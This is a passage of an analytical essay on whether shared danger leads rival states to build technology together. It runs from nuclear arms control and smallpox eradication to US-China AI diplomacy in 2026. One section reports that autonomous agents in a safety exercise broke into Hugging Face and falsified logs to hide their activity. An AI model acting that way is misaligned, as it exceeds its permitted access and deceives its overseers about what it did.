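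Gorbachev instead wanted to confine missile-defence research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, ending talks that had come close to agreement on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The two men had not agreed to share a defence, but fourteen months later they signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It let each side send inspectors to the other's missile sites to watch the destruction.

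Even a much smaller project failed under friendlier conditions. In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange warnings of missile launches. The centre would have made a false alarm less dangerous without adding to either side's weapons, but it never opened.

### Smallpox and asteroids

Rivals fear nuclear weapons mostly because they fear each other. Disease and asteroids threaten both sides regardless of what either does, so cooperating on them should be easier.

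In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Organization (WHO) that its members eradicate smallpox, which was still killing about two million people a year. The WHO adopted the goal in 1959 and began an intensified campaign in 1967 under an American epidemiologist, D. A. Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which stayed effective in hot countries. The United States paid for much of the early campaign in West and Central Africa. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

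The superpowers divided the work through an international body and did not develop a new technology together. Smallpox vaccination was almost two centuries old, and neither government could gain a military advantage from the other's vaccine. Both also saved money because they could stop vaccinating their own people and checking travellers.

During the same campaign, the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992. Eradication made the weapon more dangerous because fewer people would be immune. The Soviet government helped to eradicate a disease that threatened both sides, but it kept its weapons work secret because that work had strategic value.

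Defence against asteroids comes closer to a weapon, because one way to deflect a large asteroid at short notice is to set off a nuclear explosion near it. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. That September the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the head of Russia's nuclear corporation, Sergei Kirienko, signed an agreement on nuclear and energy research. It covered visits to each other's weapons laboratories and included asteroid defence as a possible subject.

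The agreement would have allowed joint research in the field, but the two governments did little under it. Washington suspended most nuclear cooperation after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Moscow formally suspended the agreement in October 2016. NASA ran its own deflection test in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, and China has announced plans for a separate one. An asteroid impact would be terrible but is very unlikely in any given decade, so the dispute over Ukraine easily outweighed the shared risk.

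### Groups facing a catastrophic threshold

No two historical cases differ only in the danger. Economists have tried to vary the danger alone in laboratory games modeled on climate negotiations. Players decide how much of their own money to spend on preventing a disaster that will hit the whole group if their total spending falls short of a threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. Each student's first ten chips cost ten cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid five cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The students announced a non-binding group target and personal pledge,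 and then chose once how many chips to buy.

Ten of the groups had a threshold of 150 chips. For the others, a computer drew the threshold at random after the game from a range centred on 150, with ten groups for each range. The economists had worked out in advance how wide the range could be before selfish players would stop cooperating.

Suppose the range is 145 to 155 and everyone else is buying enough for the group to reach 155, where it is safe from disaster. A player who buys one chip fewer saves €1 but loses a five-cent bonus, and so gains 95 cents. But the chance of disaster rises by 10 percentage points, which costs the player €1.50 on average (a tenth of €15), so the player should buy the chip. If the range is 140 to 160, buying one chip fewer raises the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points, which costs 75 cents on average. The player should then not buy the last chip,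 although it is worth €8 to the group as a whole. Buying it is in the player's interest only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by 95 cents.

| Threshold in chips | Prediction | Result (ten groups each) |
|---|---|---|
| 150, known exactly | Cooperate | Eight groups avoided disaster |
| 145–155 | Cooperate | Four groups made themselves completely safe; the other six had at least a 30 percent chance |
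| 140–160 | Fail | No group avoided disaster |
| 135–165 | Fail | No group avoided disaster |
| 100–200 | Fail | One group reduced its risk, by 7 percent |

Trust collapsed at the same point. When players knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged, but only 18 percent did so when the range of possible thresholds was widest. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that cooperation suffered when players did not know where the threshold was, but not when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be.

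Other teams found much the same. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they did not know the odds of each possible threshold. Governments facing a new technology usually do not know those odds either.

A warning halfway through the game might help players avoid disaster. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 40 groups of six in Australia, who contributed over ten rounds. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, then learned a narrower range in the sixth round. A range within 10 percent of the middle value led players to contribute more and lowered the chance of disaster, though not reliably, while a range within 30 percent did not.

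### From students to states

The arithmetic behind the dividing line does not depend on who is playing, so a self-interested government would face the same temptation as a student if its costs and risks had the same proportions. The economists also made their prediction before the experiment, and it was right on both sides of the line, which supports the theory better than an explanation fitted to a known outcome would.

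But in the formula, the tolerable uncertainty grows with the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from about 16 chips to about 158, and self-interested players could cooperate even with the widest range in the experiment. A nuclear war would harm a country vastly more than one more missile would benefit it, so states might cooperate despite uncertainty that kept the students from cooperating. However, states might also face a much wider range of uncertainty, because nobody knows how many weapons, or how many crises, would lead to a nuclear war.

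The students were also equals with no reason to want each other to lose. Rival states have such a reason, and a leader has more to give up than a follower. But two governments can watch each other for decades and punish cheating, which ten strangers in a one-round game cannot do. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries need such punishments when the threshold is uncertain, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

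The greatest limit of these experiments for the question of pooling is that the players don't share know-how. They pay to prevent a disaster, which is closer to cutting emissions or missiles than to building a reactor together. The results help explain when fear produces restraint, but they can't show whether it would also persuade rivals to develop the dangerous technology together.

### Restraint more often than pooling

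| Case | Rivalry | Shared danger | What the two sides did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Strong and growing | Atomic war | Rejected joint ownership |
| Nuclear locks, 1961–63 | Very strong | Unauthorised launch | Exchanged information |
| Smallpox, 1958–80 | Strong, eased by détente | Epidemics | Worked in parallel to a common plan |
| Missile defence, 1986 | Strong but easing | Nuclear attack | Turned down sharing |
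| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Easing quickly | Arms race | Jointly developed measurements |
| Russian nuclear security, from 1994 | Largely absent | Theft and accidents | Jointly developed safeguards |
| Asteroid research, 2013 | Present but muted | Impact from space | Agreed on research, then suspended it |

The superpowers shared ways of measuring explosions while they were still rivals, and ways of guarding nuclear material once they had largely stopped being rivals. Fear did not lead them to share nuclear weapons or missile defences.

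One could still argue, as with 1946, that the leaders were not frightened enough. The Cuban missile crisis is a better test. In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed that war might be days away. By the following August they had set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty ending nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Neither government seems to have considered building weapons together to reduce the danger, and it is hard to see how that would have helped, since both already had the bomb and each feared that the other would use it.

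The kind of fear matters as well as its strength. A state that fears what its rival will do with a weapon seeks limits on the rival's weapons and a way to verify them. A state that fears an accident in its rival's arsenal wants the rival to control its weapons better, which is a reason to share safety technology such as weapon locks. Only a danger that neither side could control alone would give both a reason to build the technology together, and nuclear weapons did not pose that kind of danger once each superpower could make its own.

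## Whether fear of AI could lead rivals to build it together

Unlike nuclear weapons, advanced AI might pose a danger that neither rival could control alone. Some AI developers warn that a system could one day escape its makers' control, and such a system would threaten every country, whichever one had trained it. That danger could, in principle, make rivals prefer a joint project to a race. The main rivals are the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI.

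### What the two governments say AI is worth

Donald Trump has often said that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing accuses Washington of holding back Chinese companies to build an AI monopoly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

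Official statements can exaggerate, but export policy is consistent with them. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. The best chip China can buy with a licence under these rules is the H200, the second-tier product of the US company Nvidia. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither country seems willing to depend on the other for a technology it considers vital.

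Cost is also a weaker reason to cooperate than it was for fusion. American and Chinese companies already build advanced models separately, and some American companies have begun to use the Chinese ones. In Grieco's formula, both V and k would be high.

### A product that is easy to copy

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Training it takes enormous computing power, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A finished RD-180 rocket engine was much harder to reproduce, even for someone who had one. Having the weights doesn't give someone the knowledge to train a better model, but researchers learn that when they work side by side, as German and Soviet tank engineers did at Kama.

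A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining the file. In one method, called distillation, the rival asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The Associated Press reports that the United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems.

All this makes it hard to design a clean interface like ITER's. An AI training run combines the partners' data and methods in one set of weights, and nobody can remove a partner's contribution afterwards. One country could supply the electricity and buildings and the other the chips, but both would want the finished model. They could keep the weights in a guarded facility that neither controlled alone, but their researchers would still take home what they had learned.

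The mutual dependence that has held the space station partnership together would also be weaker in a joint AI project. A Russian module is of little use without the rest of the station, but a partner that left an AI project with a copy of the weights would have the whole product. Each partner would therefore be most tempted to leave when the project succeeded. Chips can't be copied, so the state that hosted the data centre would also have an advantage in a break-up, because it would still have the chips. The American planners of 1946 saw the same problem with atomic plants and wanted to spread them among countries.

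### Military from civilian, safe from powerful

Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to fall into their "dead zone", where inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn other secrets. An incident in July 2026 shows why. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. An agent that can write and repair software can also find weaknesses in it, so an inspector checking whether a model could attack computer networks would have to test it thoroughly and would learn a good deal about its other abilities.

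Safety is nearly as hard to separate from power. American officials could explain the first nuclear locks to the Soviet Union because the idea of a lock says little about the bomb. RAND gives several examples of AI safety methods that don't have this property:

- Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones, to stop models from giving harmful answers. The same method can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology.
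- A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can double as a training exercise for cyberattacks.
- Research into how models work internally, meant to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are especially useful to developers with few chips, such as Chinese companies under export controls.

Safer AI could also lead its owner to take more risks with it. American officials kept advanced locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over its weapons would encourage the country to keep them at higher readiness. RAND suggests that China might likewise put safer but still unreliable AI into military systems, where a fault could start a crisis.

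The same system is therefore a source of both power and danger, which can support arguments for or against pooling. Governments that can't share safety without sharing power may refuse to share either. But a government that badly wants its rival's AI to be safe might conclude that it has to share the system itself.

### Five conditions for pooling

Fear of AI would lead the two governments to build it together only if five conditions held:

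1. Both believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that would hurt them as well as their rival.
2. Both think that racing makes the catastrophe more likely.
3. Both think that a joint project would be safer than the race.
4. Both prefer a joint project to mutual restraint.
5. Each can check that the other is not running a secret project.

The table uses the risk threshold from the simple model of a race to show roughly how much each condition matters. It starts from the earlier case, in which the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, the joint project carries a 5 percent risk and a catastrophe is far worse than losing (C = 9), and changes one assumption at a time. The figures are again illustrative.

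| Assumption changed | The leader should pool if the risk of racing is above |
|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 7% |
| The leader's chance of winning is 90 percent | 9% |
| The partner has a 50 percent chance of defecting to a secret project | 11% |
| The joint project carries a 15 percent risk | 17% |
| A catastrophe would be no worse than losing the race (C = 0) | 32% |

The first condition matters most. A leader that considers catastrophe no worse than defeat should keep racing unless the danger is very high, and one that thinks racing carries almost no risk should race in every row.

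For a leading state that is already frightened of AI, the next most important factor is whether a joint project would be safer than racing. Each percentage point of risk in the joint project raises the level of racing risk that would justify pooling by almost a point. A leader that puts the risk of racing at 20 percent should still race if a joint project would lower the risk only to 19 percent, but it should pool if the project would lower the risk to 18 percent. A government that thinks AI is dangerous at any speed has little reason to pool, because ending the race would do little to reduce the danger.

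Secret projects matter less than one might expect, as long as the leader fears the catastrophe and cheating is not almost certain. With an 80 percent chance that the partner cheats, the threshold rises to 20 percent. But in the model, losing to a cheat is no worse than losing an open race. If a secret project could give its owner a permanent advantage, a government would have good reason to give the fifth condition more weight.

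The fourth condition differs for the two sides. The leader should prefer pooling to restraint only if the risk of restraint exceeds 7 percent, the same threshold as for racing. For a follower with a 30 percent chance of winning, the threshold is 3 percent, because it gains more from an equal share. If restraint carries a risk between 3 and 7 percent, the follower should want a joint laboratory, while the leader should want both sides to slow down.

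### Do the leaders believe the danger?

On 26 September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI, comparing them to climate change and to the investigation of his 2016 campaign, both of which he calls hoaxes, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this even with Xi's position.

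MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* cites a Politico poll from late September in which two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Among the Trump supporters polled, 44 percent would have preferred a pause in AI development. A later president might therefore take the danger more seriously than Trump does, though worry about AI doesn't imply support for sharing technology with China.

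China's government has expressed a different fear. In September Chen Yixin, the head of its Ministry of State Security, warned that people "with ulterior motives" could use AI against the country's political and ideological security. He singled out models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which he said could threaten critical infrastructure. As with nuclear weapons, fear of what a rival will do gives a state reason to seek limits or to build better models of its own, but little reason to build them with the rival.

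Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, comes closer to meeting the first two conditions. In September he called for slower development on safety grounds and wrote that pacing it worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he also wants the United States to keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. He said he hoped Trump and Xi might eventually achieve a "speed limit" on AI, though he thought this would be very difficult. So even an executive alarmed by the race prefers restraint to pooling technology, and he has a commercial interest in keeping his company's technology out of a joint project.

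### The case for a joint laboratory

The most ambitious proposals would replace the race with a single laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The consortium would develop the most advanced systems, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else, jointly support the consortium and share the benefits. The three argued that this would make a runaway system much less likely while leaving companies free to build narrower AI. They set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the ban.

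Their plan resembles the 1946 United States proposal for an international owner of atomic energy. It would make cheating just as easy to define, but could run into the same quarrel over who gives up an advantage first. Sastry and colleagues suggest investing step by step, which is one answer to that problem.

The argument is most persuasive if the United States and China are nearly level, as the race model implied. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He sees this as an obstacle to cooperation, because a country that still hopes to win has less reason to stop. That is true, but his objection is weaker if both governments come to think the race is likely to end badly even for the winner.

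Advocates can also use the ease of copying to support their case. If China's skilled researchers will discover most American secrets anyway, as RAND concedes they probably will, then guarding the secrets only delays China, and the United States would lose less by sharing them than it seems. RAND replies that a lead of a few months could still be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. But faster progress would also give both sides less time to make their systems safe, which strengthens the argument for ending the race.

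Some proposals for cooperation are much more modest. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research, whose partners would share costs and test ways to verify how the machines are used. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* suggests a permanent dialogue led by senior officials, with quarterly meetings in a neutral country and joint research "where appropriate". Bishop, who wrote the proposal with Astra, an OpenAI model, doubts that politics will allow such a dialogue. He argues for cooperation because some risks, such as an AI-assisted biological catastrophe, would hurt both countries and neither can fully protect itself alone. He would leave the broader technological competition in place.

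### The case against

On 29 September Trump ruled out a joint venture with China, saying that the Chinese would "immediately gain access to things that we know that they don't know", MyJoyOnline reports. Three days earlier he had told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He reasons like the leader in Grieco's example. He is also right about the risk of leakage, and Belfield, who takes the dangers of AI far more seriously than Trump, has a similar worry about espionage.

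The usual reply is that a lead is worth little if the race ends in catastrophe. Nobody can show that it will end that way, and a leader who doubts the danger has no reason to accept the argument. This part of the dispute is therefore mostly about how likely catastrophe is, so better evidence could change the outcome.

A harder problem for a joint laboratory is that it would need much the same verification as an agreement to slow down. If the United States and China could each be sure that the other had no secret project, they could agree to slow down without sharing their know-how. If they could not be sure, a joint laboratory would not protect them, because either country could use what it learned there in a secret project at home. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, told Fox News in September that in AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify", in contrast to the nuclear dealings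 with the Soviet Union. If he is right, neither an agreement to slow down nor a joint laboratory would work.

A joint laboratory may have two advantages over a freeze. Under a freeze, each side gives up the technology's benefits, so the temptation to break the agreement may grow every year. A joint laboratory could deliver some of those benefits and make staying in the agreement more attractive. Its staff would also see the partner's best researchers at work and might notice if they disappeared to another project. Data centres outside the laboratory would still need to be inspected.

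A joint laboratory is also far from certain to be safer. Its members might still rush to stay ahead of countries outside it. They would also come to rely on the same system, so a flaw that its developers missed would affect them all at once. Supporters and opponents are both guessing about its safety, because no one has run such a laboratory.

Finally, a joint project has to survive changes of government. A *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by the news site Minval Politika reports an unspoken consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return after Trump leaves office, if not sooner. According to the article, China therefore wants to secure trade deals and other gains while relations are good. A government that expects its partner to turn hostile in a few years will hesitate to depend on a laboratory the two would have to run together for decades.

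### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

Researchers still cooperate more than governments do. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers who write about AI safety, and it kept that position through 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, and the steep fall in joint papers on neural networks suggests that this cooperation has become harder in AI generally.

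The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI, but the governments had made little progress by mid-September.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents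 would be serious enough to report, or what one side would tell the other.

Several specialists told VOA how such a channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first need a system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without such rules, the channel might never open, like the missile-warning centre that Clinton and Putin planned for Moscow.

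In November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that Washington had established the AI dialogue. He said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report. He was describing a plan, so his remarks are not evidence that either side has shared any testing methods.

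Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If so, the understanding is broader than the one Biden reached on nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that this commitment does not appear in any of the written statements from the talks. China's foreign ministry said both countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a person would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

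These measures all address the dangers of AI, but none involves building models together. The incident channel and the promised exchange of testing practices would be ways to share information. Under the Shenzhen understanding, each side is supposed to control its own forces, so they would work separately toward a common aim.

The timing of the chip limits is evidence for the weak version of the claim. Relations were unusually warm in the autumn of 2026. The two leaders had met three times in about six months, their armed forces were talking regularly, and a senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, said the United States was not trying to strangle China (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Washington still tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The value both governments place on AI explains this better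 than hostility does. A scandal at Nvidia may also have contributed to the decision, because it had set off an argument within the administration about chip sales.

China and the United States are also each forming groups of partner countries. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, in July 2026, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). They include Russia and Pakistan. The American-led group, Pax Silica, dates from late 2025 and aims to secure the supply chains that AI needs. Japan, Britain, Australia and the European Union take part. China has also invited the European Commission to join its organisation, but no EU country was a member when the news site Zerkalo.az reported the offer. CERN and Dubna developed in much the same way on opposite sides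 of the Cold War divide, though the two AI groups deal with governance and supply chains, not building models.

As of early December, the Shenzhen understanding appears to have been the latest on AI between the two governments. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Meanwhile, Washington is working with its own companies, six of which have signed a voluntary accord to hire outside auditors by the end of December and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). This could matter to the talks with Beijing because, before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive discussions could begin only once the United States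 showed that its safety rules bound its own companies.

### Safety research that rivals might share

Even if the two countries cannot set up a joint laboratory, they might do some safety research together. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of such research. They assessed how much cooperation in each area would risk advancing dangerous AI abilities in general, helping the rival catch up, exposing other national secrets, or giving a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The table summarizes their assessments.

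| Area of research | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly not | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, about chips and data centres | Possible, through hidden backdoors |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Very little | Very little | Little, apart from self-serving standards |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners might notice | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Likely without safeguards |
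| Testing of models | Only indirectly | Possible, through methods that bring out a model's full ability | Likely in fields such as cyberattacks | Depends on access to the models |

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. A method for confirming that figure need not help anyone train a better model. Rival states can also agree in advance on what the method may reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another but limits the resolution of the cameras.

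The hardest part is that some methods depend on detailed knowledge of the other side's chips, and a dishonest partner could build in a means of faking compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software openly and paying people who find flaws in it. American and Soviet scientists faced a similar problem when they measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and they solved it well enough for a treaty to take effect.

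Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for protecting model weights from theft. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Developers on both sides have already published voluntary safety commitments that officials could compare. China and the United States also took part in the first international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in May 2024. The main risk is political, because governments and companies use standard-setting to favour themselves.

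Testing is more sensitive, because a tester has to find out the most a model can do. Researchers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built this into some systems. A partner that learned such a technique from a joint test could use it to improve its own models. Shared computing clusters and software are risky because people can use them for almost anything.

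These ratings are the judgement of a group of experts and are not based on measurements. They also cover only the risks, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, so they do not show which area would do the most good. Protocols may score well partly because they contain little that is new. Verification promises more benefit because both restraint and a joint laboratory would need it, and research on it could begin before the two governments chose either.

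RAND is more cautious and thinks the United States may do best to avoid technical cooperation altogether, which would exclude much of the work on verification. It recommends talking about how to manage risks, where to draw red lines and how to report incidents. It thinks Americans could learn something from China, whose three existing AI regulations all require some form of incident reporting. Both analyses therefore favour the incident channel, the subject the two governments chose first. They give more reason for caution about the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects. The risk depends on what is exchanged, because an outline of when to test a model reveals little, while the tests themselves could reveal a great deal.
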